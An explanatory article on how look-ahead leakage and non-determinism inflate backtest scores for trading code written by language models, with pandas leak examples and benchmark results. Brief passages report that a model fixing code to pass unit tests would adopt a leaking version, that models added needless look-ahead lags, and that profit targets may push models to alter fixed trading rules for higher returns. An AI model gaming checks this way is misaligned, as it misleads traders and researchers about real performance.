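# Look-ahead leakage and non-determinism in backtests of AI-written trading code

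## How a harness turns AI-written trading code into a score

A backtest simulates what a trading strategy would have traded and earned on past market data. It steps through stored prices, applies the strategy's exactly stated rules, records every trade the rules call for, and adds up the result. Backtesting is an old idea, but a trader can now describe a strategy in a paragraph of plain English and have a large language model write the program, usually in Python.

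A second program, the harness, then runs that code on stored market data, checks it and scores it. Traders may use the score to choose a strategy, and researchers use it to rank models. The score can be too high for reasons unrelated to the strategy's quality. One is look-ahead leakage, which occurs when a simulated decision uses information that was not available at the time. Another is non-determinism, which occurs when runs that should be identical produce different outputs. It can inflate the score if someone keeps only the favourable outputs. In *SysTradeBench*, a benchmark for AI-written trading systems, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that both faults can inflate backtest results and are hard to detect without diagnostics built into the harness.

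### From a paragraph of English to a trade log

Suppose the description is "if today's closing price is above yesterday's, hold the share for the next day; otherwise hold cash." To turn this into a program, someone must also specify which share to trade, how much money to use, the price at which each order goes through, and what to do on the first day, when there is no earlier closing price to compare. Cao and colleagues specify these details in a strategy document and a companion file of parameters, entry and exit rules, and constraints, which the model may not alter. For one strategy that buys after unusual price falls, the file sets a 20-day averaging window, a threshold two standard deviations below the average, and a forced sale at a 10% loss.

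*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to write a single Python function that takes a table of prices and returns a series of signals, which are instructions to invest or stay in cash. Each row of the table is a bar, which gives the open, high, low and close prices and the volume for a fixed interval such as a day or a minute. *BacktestBench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a step between bars and signals. It first computes factors, which are numbers derived from the raw bars, such as a five-day average price, and then compares them with a threshold to get a yes-or-no signal. In the rule above, the factor is the change in the closing price, and the signal is yes when the change is positive.

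The harness runs the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, because nobody may have read the code beforehand. The SysTradeBench sandbox has no network connection, allows reading only from the data folder and writing only to the log folder, and stops the program after ten minutes. The code must also pass validity gates, which are pass-or-fail checks done before any scoring. One gate runs the program three times, each with a different seed (the number that fixes the sequence a random-number generator produces), and compares the trades.

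The backtest engine is the part of the harness that turns signals into fills, which are simulated trades with a time and a price. Harnesses differ a good deal in how they do this. BacktestBench decides on day *T* from data up to day *T* − 1, buys at the opening price, sells at the closing price and charges no costs. AlphaForgeBench charges 0.1% on every purchase and every sale. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) sets the entry price at the close of the same bar that produced the signal. Any of these can be defensible, but a reader cannot interpret the score without knowing which one applied.

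The engine writes the fills into a trade log, with their times, prices and quantities and the profit or loss on each completed trade. The rest is arithmetic. If $V_t$ is the value of cash and shares at the end of day $t$, the day's return is $r_t = (V_t - V_{t-1})/V_{t-1}$. The usual headline figure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation, scaled up to a year of 252 trading days:

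$$\text{Sharpe} = \sqrt{252}\;\frac{\bar r - r_f}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean daily return, $r_f$ the daily risk-free rate and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the daily returns. Steady gains give a higher ratio than erratic gains with the same mean.

### The rule on six prices

Let the closing prices on six days be 100, 102, 101, 104, 103 and 106, and let the engine ignore costs.

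| Day | Close | Signal after the close | Position during the day | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none (no earlier price) | cash | – |
| 2 | 102 | hold | cash | 0 |
| 3 | 101 | cash | share | −0.98% |
| 4 | 104 | hold | cash | 0 |
| 5 | 103 | cash | share | −0.96% |
| 6 | 106 | hold | cash | 0 |

The strategy holds the share twice, as it falls from 102 to 101 and from 104 to 103. Its total return is (101/102) × (103/104) − 1, or about −1.9%. Buying on day 1 and holding would have returned 6%. The rule buys after a rise, and in this series the price falls the day after every rise except the last, so a correct backtest should show a loss. The signal on day 6 earns nothing because the data end there.

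The example assumes an order type that lets the strategy buy at 102, the same closing price it uses to compute its signal. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a critical review of 18 studies, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a trade based on a closing price normally cannot be filled at that price unless the harness specifies an order type that allows it.

The five daily returns from day 2 to day 6 give an annualised Sharpe ratio of −11.6 if the risk-free rate is zero. Five days is too short a period for this number to serve as a forecast, but it shows how much the conventions matter even when the trades stay the same. With the daily risk-free rate of 0.0001 that Wang and colleagues use in BacktestBench, the ratio becomes −11.9. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) omits the risk-free rate from its formula, which gives −11.6 again. Calculating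 the standard deviation by dividing by *n* (the default in the Python library NumPy) instead of *n* − 1 (the default in pandas) gives −13.0. Applying AlphaForgeBench's 0.1% cost to each of the four fills increases the loss from 1.9% to 2.3%.

### What the model decides and what the code can reach

In the pipeline described so far, the language model runs only once, to write the program. Many studies instead have the model itself choose every trade. In the benchmark from *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), for example, the agents make a new decision at every fifth close. A model that decided at every close would make about 1,260 decisions over five years of US trading, and each one is another chance for the output to vary.

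Zhang and colleagues built AlphaForgeBench around the contrast between models that trade directly and models that write trading programs. They report that models trading directly produce different sequences of trades on identical data, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. When a model writes a program instead, the model's randomness affects only the writing of the code, which a deterministic engine then runs. Across five programs generated separately from each strategy description, results typically varied about a tenth as much as they did between descriptions. This comparison makes the variation look small, because the descriptions cover very different strategies. Still, anyone can save a program and run it again to reproduce its result, though the result may change if the code draws random numbers without a fixed seed.

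Harnesses also differ in how they give the program data. Some, including SysTradeBench, pass it the whole price table at the start. BacktestBench does this by loading the table into the environment where the model's code runs. In the six-price example, the closes for days 3 to 6 are already in memory while the program works out the signal for day 2. Unless the harness adds a guard, as Cao and colleagues do, only the program's own indexing keeps those later closes out of the calculation. The arrangement is popular because one line of code can compare every close with the one before it, which matters when the data hold about a million one-minute bars per asset, as SysTradeBench's cryptocurrency data do.

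Other harnesses deliver one bar at a time. The engine in MintEval calls the strategy at each close, copies in the new bar just before the call, and raises an error if the code tries to read the next one. LEAN, the engine of the trading platform QuantConnect, works similarly. According to QuantConnect's documentation page *Time Modeling*, LEAN passes a bar to the algorithm at the bar's end time because the closing price does not exist earlier. Free data providers, according to the same page, commonly label a bar with its start time. An hourly bar labelled 10:00 may then contain the price at 11:00.

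Delivering bars in order controls only when the code receives each bar. If the figures in a bar were later corrected, the code receives the corrected figures at the bar's original time. Point-in-time data, which is stored as it was known on each past date, solves this problem. Delivery order also has no effect on what the model learned before it wrote the code. A model whose training cutoff (the date its training data ends) is in 2025 may well know which shares soared in 2023.

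### What the code benchmarks score

The main benchmarks for this kind of code mostly score correctness rather than profit. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) checks in four stages whether code written for 400 strategy descriptions compiles, runs in a backtest, makes at least one trade, and matches its description according to a language model acting as judge. *MARKET-BENCH* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) measures how far the program's profit, drawdown and other figures are from those of a reference backtest, and keeps the best of up to three attempts. MintEval compares the program's positions with those of a reference program, bar by bar. BacktestBench marks the final answer, which for a calculated figure must be within 0.001 of the true value. SysTradeBench grades code that passes its pass/fail checks on fidelity to the description, risk control, reliability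 and signs of robustness on later data.

Code that runs can still differ greatly from what the trader asked for. In QuantCode-Bench, the best model on a first attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded), wrote code that compiled every time, but only 75.8% of its programs passed all four stages. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 produced runnable code for all 200 MintEval tasks it received. Wang and colleagues found that 57.5% of those programs behaved exactly like the reference, while 27.5% differed from it on more than a tenth of the bars on which either program held or targeted a position. Such errors are easy to miss because one misused parameter can produce a plausible but wrong profit curve, according to *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions that models answer by running backtests.

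This kind of mistake can happen without leakage or non-determinism. The score then applies to a different strategy, which may be better or worse than the one described.

### Bias and spread

Leakage and non-determinism distort a score in different ways, and a small piece of notation makes the difference plain. Write the score of run *i* as

$$\text{score}_i = s + b + e_i$$

where $s$ is the score the strategy would get on honest information, $b$ is the shift due to leakage, and $e_i$ varies from run to run with an average of zero. Averaging over many runs shrinks the last term towards nothing and leaves $b$ exactly where it was. Leakage therefore raises the expected score. Non-determinism by itself only spreads the scores out, and it raises the reported score when someone selects among the runs.

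In a hypothetical example, a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and five runs give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is correct, so the results mislead only if someone reports the 0.9 alone. If a leak adds 1.0 to every run, the results range from 1.1 to 1.9. Their spread is unchanged, but their average is 1.0 too high.

(A leak can also lower a score. A rule that buys after falls would look ruinous if a timing error charged it with the very fall that triggered the purchase. But people tend to go looking for the bug when a backtest loses money, and the flattering leaks are the ones likely to survive.)

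*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) shows that a leak can pass statistical checks undetected. The experiment used a design window for building and choosing strategies, and a later test window, kept back to judge them. Gencay planted a strategy that knew the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design window and 51.5 in the test window, against 1.15 and 0.60 for holding the same universe of stocks. Keeping the test window back did not expose the leak, because the strategy knew the next day's return there too. The strategy also scored 1.00, the maximum, on the deflated Sharpe ratio, which is the probability that a Sharpe ratio exceeds what the best of the recorded trials would reach by luck. A trial is one strategy version or run that somebody evaluated before choosing the one to report. The leak was extreme by design, so the experiment does not measure the size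 of ordinary leaks, but it shows that a correction for luck cannot be relied on to remove a leak.

Keeping leaks out does not correct for selection. Gencay recorded 102 trials in a search that used tools designed to exclude look-ahead. The best trial had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design window and 0.18 in the test window. Xu and colleagues stress that repeated runs describe random variation and do not undo the choice of a favourable configuration.

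The two faults can also make each other worse. A model that writes ten programs from one description may put a leak into just one of them. That program's unusually good result can look like ordinary variation between runs, and anyone who keeps the program with the highest Sharpe ratio will probably keep the one that leaks.

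## How generated code reads the future

Every figure in a price table has a reference time, which is the time it describes, and an availability time, which is the first moment anyone could have read it. A week's average price, for example, describes Monday as much as Friday, but nobody can compute it before Friday's close. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, builds a theory of leakage on this difference.

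If a harness loads the whole table at the start and adds no guard, code can use such a figure too early without causing an error or warning. Freqtrade, an open-source trading bot, works this way, and its documentation page *Lookahead analysis* warns that the resulting bias is sometimes very easy to introduce and very hard to detect.

The snippets below use pandas, a Python library for handling tables. The column `close` holds closing prices, and `shift(1)` moves a column down one row, so each row shows the previous row's value.

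### The missing lag

```python
up = close > close.shift(1)
gain = up * close.pct_change()                             # wrong
gain = up.shift(1, fill_value=False) * close.pct_change()  # right
```

The column `up` marks the days that closed higher than the day before, and `pct_change()` gives each day's return. Nobody knows whether a day closed higher until it is over. The wrong line multiplies the signal by that same day's return, so the strategy earns the rise that triggered its purchase. The right line moves the signal down a row, so the strategy earns the next day's return instead.

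On the six prices of the earlier example, the missing lag reverses the result.

| Day | Close | Return for the day | Strategy with the lag | Strategy without the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | +2.00% | 0 | +2.00% |
| 3 | 101 | −0.98% | −0.98% | 0 |
| 4 | 104 | +2.97% | 0 | +2.97% |
| 5 | 103 | −0.96% | −0.96% | 0 |
| 6 | 106 | +2.91% | 0 | +2.91% |
| Total | | +6.0% | −1.9% | +8.1% |

The last total is 1.02 × (104/101) × (106/103) − 1. The leaky program beats buying and holding because it holds the share on the three days it rises, whereas the correct program holds it on the two days it falls. The leak raises the annualised Sharpe ratio from −11.6 to +16.8.

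Adding a shift everywhere does not solve the problem. *Why do we shift() to get future returns / fill positions?*, a support answer from the backtesting platform QuantRocket, explains that a signal based on the closing price needs the shift if the trade takes place the next day, but probably not if it takes place in the same session. Some harnesses also apply the lag themselves. MintEval calls the strategy at each close and gets back the position to hold from then on, so another shift in the strategy code would delay every trade by a bar. A model given only the trader's paragraph cannot determine which convention applies.

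### Values from later rows

A negative shift moves a column up instead of down.

```python
up = close.shift(-1) > close   # wrong: tomorrow's close
up = close > close.shift(1)    # right
```

Cao and colleagues list look-ahead through `shift(-1)` among the failures of model-written strategies in SysTradeBench. Models may write this expression partly because it has a proper use, which is to supply tomorrow's return as the target when training a forecasting model. The leak occurs when that column is used as an input. On the six prices, a program that uses the wrong line and then applies a correct one-day lag holds the share on days 2, 4 and 6 and earns the same 8.1% as before. Checking that each fill comes after its signal would therefore miss the leak, but scanning the code for negative shifts would probably catch it.

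A centred rolling window has the same effect without a minus sign.

```python
avg = close.rolling(3, center=True).mean()   # wrong
avg = close.rolling(3).mean()                # right
```

The wrong version uses a centred average of yesterday, today and tomorrow. Centring makes sense when an analyst smooths a finished chart, because it keeps the smoothed line from trailing behind the prices. Suppose a trading rule buys for the next day whenever the close is below this average. On day 3 the centred average is (102 + 101 + 104)/3, or 102.3, and the close of 101 is below it only because the average includes the next day's close of 104. The rule buys before both of the later rises and makes 6.0%. With the trailing average it never trades, because no close is below the average of the three days ending with it.

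temporalcv's *Feature Engineering Safety Guide*, written for a Python package that checks time-series models, goes further and treats even the trailing average as a leak, because it includes the current value. That is right in the guide's example, where the current value is the thing to be predicted. It is wrong for a strategy that computes its signal after the close and trades afterwards. But the current bar can cause trouble there too. Wang and colleagues found generated programs that compared the price with a breakout level taken from a window containing the current bar, so that the breakout could never happen.

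Gaps in the data give code another way to reach forward.

```python
close = close.bfill()   # wrong: copies the next known price back
close = close.ffill()   # right: carries the last known price on
```

If the price for day 3 were missing, backward filling would replace it with day 4's 104, and the rise would appear a day early. Forward filling would repeat day 2's 102 and show no change. With longer gaps, backward filling brings in data from further in the future. When quarterly earnings are placed beside daily prices, `bfill` copies each new figure into the weeks before its publication.

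### Averages, hourly bars and daily totals

Models often rescale a price by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one threshold works for both cheap and expensive shares.

```python
z = (close - close.mean()) / close.std()                          # wrong
z = (close - close.expanding().mean()) / close.expanding().std()  # right
```

The wrong line uses the mean of the whole sample, which here is 102.7. A rule that buys below the mean then holds the share on days 2, 3 and 4 and makes 4%. The right line uses the mean of only the prices so far. No close in the series is below that mean, so the rule makes no trades. The leak comes from the later prices collectively. Because the series rises, they pull the full-sample mean above the early prices, so the day 1 price of 100 already counts as below the mean. temporalcv's *Failure Cases Guide* lists a similar error,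 a threshold set at a quantile of the full series.

Leaks can also enter when code combines short bars into longer ones, which pandas calls resampling.

```python
hourly = close.resample("h").last()                                  # wrong
hourly = close.resample("h", label="right", closed="right").last()   # right
```

By default, pandas labels an hourly bar with the start of the hour, as free data providers often do. A program that matches hourly rows to minute rows by time will then, at 10:01, use the last price before 11:00. The pandas guide *Time series / date functionality* warns that the default may lead to unintended looking ahead, and gives an example in which a value from Sunday lands on the previous Friday. Because pandas labels weekly and month-end bars with the end of their interval by default, but daily and hourly bars with the start, changing "W" to "D" can introduce a leak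 into a program that was safe on weekly bars.

The corrected line assumes that each minute price is stamped with the time it became known. If the rows are stamped with their start times instead, the 11:00 row covers the minute after 11:00, and `closed="right"` includes it in the hour ending at 11:00. Data stamped this way need `closed="left"` with `label="right"`.

Code that looks up bars by number instead of by time can make the same mistake. In MintEval, Wang and colleagues found programs on 15-minute bars that read the hourly price as `htf.close[t // 4]`. With bars numbered from 0, bar 5 is the second quarter of the second hour, and `5 // 4` gives 1, the number of the hour still in progress. The expression reads an unfinished hour on three of every four bars. The last completed hour is number `(t + 1) // 4 - 1`. For the first three bars this gives −1, which in an ordinary Python list or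 array selects the last element, here the end of the sample, so the code has to skip those bars. MintEval's engine raised an error at the leaky lookups, which came from open-weight models, but an engine without that check would have run them.

Daily totals caused the best-documented case of look-ahead leakage in a working research system. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of its trading-research system, in which a language model wrote its own input features as code. One feature was meant to show how busy the day had been so far.

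```python
share = volume.cumsum() / volume.sum()                  # wrong
share = volume.cumsum() / past_totals.tail(20).mean()   # right
```

Here `volume` holds one day's trading volume minute by minute, and `past_totals` holds the totals of earlier days. The wrong line divides the volume so far by the day's final total, which nobody knows until the close. If 3 million shares have traded by noon and the feature is 0.3, the day's total must be 10 million, so the code has advance information that afternoon trading will be heavy. This error would not be visible in a description of the feature as "volume so far as a share of normal volume". Guo and colleagues report the same fault in a second feature, which summed all of the current day's bars and was then read at midday.

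They noticed the leak because the feature's information coefficient, which measures how well forecasts line up with later returns, was far above that of comparable features on held-out data. The advantage disappeared when they split the data afresh. A person then traced it to the denominator, though a weaker leak might never have prompted the audit.

### What a leak is worth

A short calculation shows how weak a leak can be and still matter. Suppose daily returns $r$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each day the strategy either buys or sells short, which means that it profits from a fall. It gets the direction right with probability $p$, regardless of the size of the move. It then earns $|r|$ when right and loses $|r|$ when wrong. For a normal distribution the average size of a move is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8σ, so the average daily profit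 is

$$\mu = (2p-1)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The square of the profit is $r^2$ whether the strategy was right or wrong, and $r^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. The variance of the profit is therefore $\sigma^2 - \mu^2$. With a risk-free rate of zero and no costs, the annual Sharpe ratio is

$$\text{Sharpe} = \sqrt{252}\;\frac{(2p-1)\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1-(2p-1)^2\,(2/\pi)}}.$$

The volatility σ cancels out, so the answer is the same for a calm share and a volatile one. The last column of the table converts each accuracy into the number of days a year on which the strategy's direction would have to be guaranteed correct, if a coin toss decided it on all the others.

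| Days with the right direction | Annual Sharpe ratio | Days of certain knowledge a year |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 52% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 55% | 1.3 | 25 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 50 |
| 75% | 6.9 | 126 |
| 100% | 21 | 252 |

A strategy that can only hold the share or stay in cash, like the rule in the six-price example, gets about 10.8 from perfect knowledge. Real returns include more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce, which makes the typical move smaller relative to σ and lowers all these figures somewhat.

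Large leaks are easy to notice because few people would believe a Sharpe ratio of 21, or the one near 35 from Gencay's planted strategy, which had many stocks to choose from. But a leak that reveals the direction on only ten days a year adds about 0.5 to the Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill, and one that reveals it on 25 days adds 1.3. Researchers hope to see results like these, and a reader can't dismiss 1.3 as absurd, because Guo and colleagues reported a Sharpe ratio of up to 2.5 on held-out data and about 2.0 under a stricter procedure after closing off their leaks.

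Statistics are little help in detecting leaks this small. Over five years of daily data, the standard error of a measured annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.45 (roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years), so the ten-day leak changes the ratio by about as much as ordinary luck does. An occasional backward-filled gap or slightly misplaced timestamp can easily cause a leak of this size, and it will not be visible in the profit curve.

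### How often models break time order

*ALPHAQT-BENCH* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, measured how often model-written code breaks time order. The benchmark has 270 tasks, 30 in each of nine categories. Each task describes a calculation on one stock's daily prices, such as the volatility of the last 20 days, and the model must write a Python function that returns one value per day. Three fifths of the tasks are at the hardest of three difficulty levels. The prompt forbids using future data. It also forbids loops, which ran 600 to 2,000 times slower than whole-column operations in two timed examples.

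The benchmark checks that every program runs on both artificial and real prices, respects time order, matches an expert-approved solution, and contains no loops. To test time order, it runs the program once on the full price history and once on each of five shortened histories that stop at earlier dates. For every day that a shortened history includes, the program's values must exactly equal those from the full run. If the value for 3 March changes when the data after 3 March are removed, the program was using that later data.

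The counts below follow from the percentages that Luo and colleagues publish for twelve models.

| Model | Programs that ran, of 270 | Of these, broke time order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 268 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 265 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 262 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 121 | 0 | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 264 | 1 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 226 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 266 | 4 | 1.5% |
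| DeepSeek-V3 | 259 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 247 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 | 4 | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 234 | 11 | 4.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 221 | 13 | 5.9% |

Of about 2,760 runnable programs, 42 (1.5%) used future data. The share was about 3% in the category of tasks designed to induce this error. In that category, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced only two leaking programs out of 30 tasks, DeepSeek-R1 one and Qwen 2.5 7B three, though Luo and colleagues describe this as a "substantial fraction". All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors, so the table is a poor guide to the best current models.

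A leak rate of 1.5% is low for one program, but if each program leaked independently at that rate, a search over 100 programs would have a 78% chance of including at least one leak.

The benchmark also doesn't test for the simplest error, a missing lag between signal and fill, because its functions only return signals and no engine trades on them. The comparison `close > close.shift(1)` would pass because it uses no future data, yet trading on that same signal without the lag turned a 1.9% loss into an 8.1% gain above. The tasks also use one stock's daily bars, which gives a model few chances to misalign hourly bars or divide by a day's final volume. Complete trading programs have more places where such errors can occur, so their leak rate could well be higher.

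Programs that ran and respected time order still failed in other ways. At the hardest level, 98.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's programs ran, but only 79.0% gave the right numbers and 64.1% passed all four checks. Some of the errors came from unnecessary protection against look-ahead. One task was to compute the percentage of rising days in the last 20. Llama 3.1 70B's program shifted the returns by a day, with a comment that this was to avoid look-ahead bias, so it covered the 20 days up to yesterday instead of the 20 days up to today. In a manual review of 50 failures from three models, needless lags like this made up about 15% of the cases from Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

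Luo and colleagues suggest that general safety training causes the habit. The prompt's own ban on look-ahead seems a simpler explanation, but they did not test it on these two models. When they gave Grok 4 a shorter prompt without the ban, its violations fell from one to none, so at least for that model, the ban was not preventing violations.

### Why unit tests let leaks through

Programmers normally check a function with unit tests, which run it on a small input and compare the output with a known answer. Here is a unit test for the rescaling function from the catalogue above.

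```python
z = scale(pd.Series([1, 2, 3]))
assert list(z) == [-1, 0, 1]
```

The version that uses the whole sample passes the test. Its arithmetic is correct, since the three prices have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The version that uses only past prices fails because it returns no value for the first day, 0.71 for the second and 1 for the third. A model that repairs its code until the tests pass would replace the version that uses only past prices with the one that leaks future prices.

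The expected answer specifies each value but not when it could have been known. Luo and colleagues criticise general coding benchmarks such as HumanEval for the same reason, describing their tests as "agnostic to time". A model can score highly on these benchmarks even if it routinely writes centred averages.

Small test inputs also hide leaks in other ways. Backward filling does nothing unless the data have a gap, and test data rarely do. A test that checks only the last row gives the code no later data to read. With `shift(-1)`, the last row compares an empty value with a price, which pandas evaluates as false, so the output looks like a reasonable signal to stay in cash.

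Under Fonseca's definition, code is free of look-ahead if any two runs with the same data up to a given moment produce the same decision at that moment, whatever the later data contain. Better examples would not solve the problem, because checking this condition takes two runs and a unit test makes only one. Running `scale` a second time on just the first two prices changes the first day's value from −1 to −0.71, which shows that the value depends on later prices.

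## Leakage from the engine, the data, the feedback and the model's memory

Code that passes this two-run check can still get a score that depends on the future. The engine may fill orders at a price that was no longer available, or the stored data may contain later corrections. Someone may have shown the model the code's test results between versions, or the model may have read about the test period during training. Reading the strategy's code may not reveal any of these problems.

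### Filling at the signal's own close

The six-price example let the strategy buy at the same closing price that produced its signal, and many backtests do the same. A real trader who waits for that price normally has to trade at the next day's open, so the engine includes the overnight move in the strategy's return when it shouldn't. An order sent to the closing auction can get the closing price, but exchanges stop accepting most of these orders some minutes before the close, so the signal would have to come from an earlier price.

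A one-day lag does not remove this fault. The corrected line from the six-price example multiplies yesterday's signal by the return from yesterday's close to today's, which means buying at the close that produced the signal. To trade at the next open, the code needs opening prices (`opens` below) and a second day of lag.

```python
gain = up.shift(1, fill_value=False) * close.pct_change()   # fills at the signal's close
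gain = up.shift(2, fill_value=False) * opens.pct_change()   # fills at the next open
```

The difference is largest when news comes out after the close. Suppose a share closes at 100, the company publishes strong results five minutes later, and the share opens the next day at 105 and closes at 106. A trader who buys at the open makes about 1% by the close. A backtest that dates the results to the day they came out and buys at that day's close shows a 6% gain.

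rta-bench-1, the benchmark in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, includes a measurement of this effect on US shares in 2026. A simple rule bought a share for one day after a headline said that the company had beaten forecasts or raised its outlook, and sold it short after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date and trades running from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade over 444 trades. With each headline released at its publication time and trades starting at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. They earned 103.0 basis points per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second.

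That comparison changes both when the news arrives and the price at which orders fill. Another experiment on the same benchmark separates the two effects. Trading agents built on two language models received the evening's headlines before deciding, but their orders still filled at the next open. Over five days, their decisions about shares with after-close headlines earned 0.00% relative to a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Measured from the earlier close, the same decisions earned 0.53%, though with a *t*-statistic of 1.5 this could be chance. Seeing the news early seems to be worth little unless the engine also fills orders at the old price, so filling every order at the next open gives some protection against wrongly dated news.

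Strategies that use only prices can profit from the same fault. The last trade of the day may be at the price buyers are offering or the slightly higher price sellers are asking. A rule that buys after falls tends to pick days that ended on the lower price, and an engine that fills the order at that price gives the strategy a small discount that a real buyer would not get.

Cao and colleagues build same-close fills into SysTradeBench. In one test scenario, a share opens far below its recent range, and the expected trade is a purchase at that day's close, as the strategy document specifies. Code that bought at the next open would be more realistic but would not match the expected answer.

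### Data that later events have changed

An equal investment in each of rta-bench-1's 56 shares returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. The list consists of companies that are large today, so nobody could have drawn it up in January 2020. Over the 2026 test period, when the list was current, the same shares returned 11.4% and the fund 12.1%. Part of these gaps may arise because the index gives larger companies more weight, but the pattern is what survivorship bias would produce, which is the inflation of returns that comes from testing on companies that lasted or did well.

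The bias also appears in the agents' individual trades. Twenty trading days after each decision, the shares they had bought were ahead of the fund by 1.01% on average, but the shares they had sold were also ahead, by 0.94%. The purchases alone would have made the agents look skilled.

The longer the backtest, the more such a list can distort it. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested trading models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon from 2010 to 2020. If someone had put $100,000 into each stock and held it for that period, each holding would have grown to between $654,000 and $4.1 million, so almost any program that stayed invested most of the time would have looked good.

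Strategies that buy after a fall probably benefit most, because they make money when the price recovers and the companies that never recovered are missing from the list. SysTradeBench tests its strategies on Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla, among others, using prices from 2024 and 2025. This choice of shares hardly affects its ranking of models, which depends mostly on code quality, but it does affect any return quoted from the benchmark. Gencay avoids the problem by reselecting the tradeable shares from past trading activity as the backtest moves forward. That works only if the price files still include companies that later failed or were taken over.

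Selection by outcome can affect the building blocks of strategies too. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examines a published catalogue of 1,837 formulas for predicting returns, found by a language-model search. The catalogue left out every formula whose result on later data was zero or negative, so its perfect record on that data was guaranteed and cannot be used to judge the search. If a developer gave a model such a catalogue as a starting library, every strategy built from it would carry information from that later period.

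Corrections to company accounts can also leak future information into a backtest. Suppose a company reports first-quarter earnings of $1.00 a share on 25 April and corrects the figure to $0.70 in November. A database that keeps only the latest version shows $0.70 throughout. A strategy that ranks companies by earnings will then avoid the share in May, months before the correction becomes public and perhaps sends the price down. The database may also file the figure under 31 March, when the quarter ended, which lets the strategy use it 25 days before publication. Delaying all accounts by two months would fix the date but leave the wrong value. Point-in-time data fixes both, because it keeps each version with its publication date. SysTradeBench uses only prices and volumes, so its results don't show how much restated accounts can add to a score.

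Data providers also revise past prices. When a company splits each share into four, providers usually divide all its earlier prices by four so that the chart shows no sudden drop. A share that traded at $400 in 2019 and split in 2020 appears in the file at $100 in 2019. A rule that buys shares below $150 would buy it, although no trader saw that price. Companies tend to split their shares after a long rise, so a low adjusted price can be a sign that the share later rose. Rules that compare one price with another, such as today's close with yesterday's, are safe because the factor of four cancels out. Rescaling each series to equal 100 on the first day of the backtest also removes the factor.

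Limits on extreme values can leak future information if they are computed over the whole sample. Cao and colleagues cap very high prices before any strategy runs. They describe the cap both as the 99.9th percentile and as ten times the mean price, and they don't give the dates over which they compute it. If it is the percentile over two years of one-minute bars, about 1,000 of the million bars for each cryptocurrency would sit exactly at the cap. A rule that sold whenever the price stayed fixed at a record high would then sell at the top of the two years. A cap of ten times the mean would almost never apply to these assets, so it would leak almost no information.

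### Test results that go back to the model

A harness can also leak through the messages it sends the model between versions. SysTradeBench includes a revision experiment on the strategy described earlier that buys after unusual price falls. The strategy is named after the Bollinger band, a range around a moving average whose width depends on recent volatility. It sells when the price returns to its 20-bar average, or is forced to sell at a 10% loss.

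Cao and colleagues had three models, GPT-5.2, o3 and Grok-4 Fast, write the program and revise it three times. Before each revision, the model received its previous code, its scores, a list of failed checks and performance figures from the test data. It could change up to 50 lines. It could fix the handling of missing values or improve the logs, but it could not change the entry and exit rules or any parameters.

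| Revision | Return | Trades | Models with this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +11.0% | 16 | GPT-5.2 (the other two had "mixed results") |
| Second | −4.57% | 1 | all three |
| Third | +22.2% | 12 | all three |

The prompt for the third revision included targets of a Sharpe ratio of at least 1.5 and a return of at least 10%, along with all the earlier code and its scores and performance figures. In that round, the return rose by 26.8 percentage points while the average quality score fell by 0.02.

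The three programs in Cao and colleagues' study were 95.4% similar after the second revision and identical after the third. These figures don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that explicit profit targets freed the models from a "convergence trap", in which they all settle on nearly the same code.

The trade counts are more troubling, because a fixed rule applied to fixed prices has only one correct list of trades, so lists of 16, 1 and 12 trades cannot all be right. The earlier versions may have contained bugs, the data may have changed between rounds, or the models may have altered the trading logic. The benchmark's main check for altered logic tests only whether a structured description of the strategy, which each model submits alongside its program, still matches the original description. It would miss a change made only in the code. A second check compares trades on short artificial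 price series, but it mostly produces warnings for a human reviewer. A prompt that asks for a 10% return also gives a model an incentive to choose whichever repair raises the profit, whether or not it is correct.

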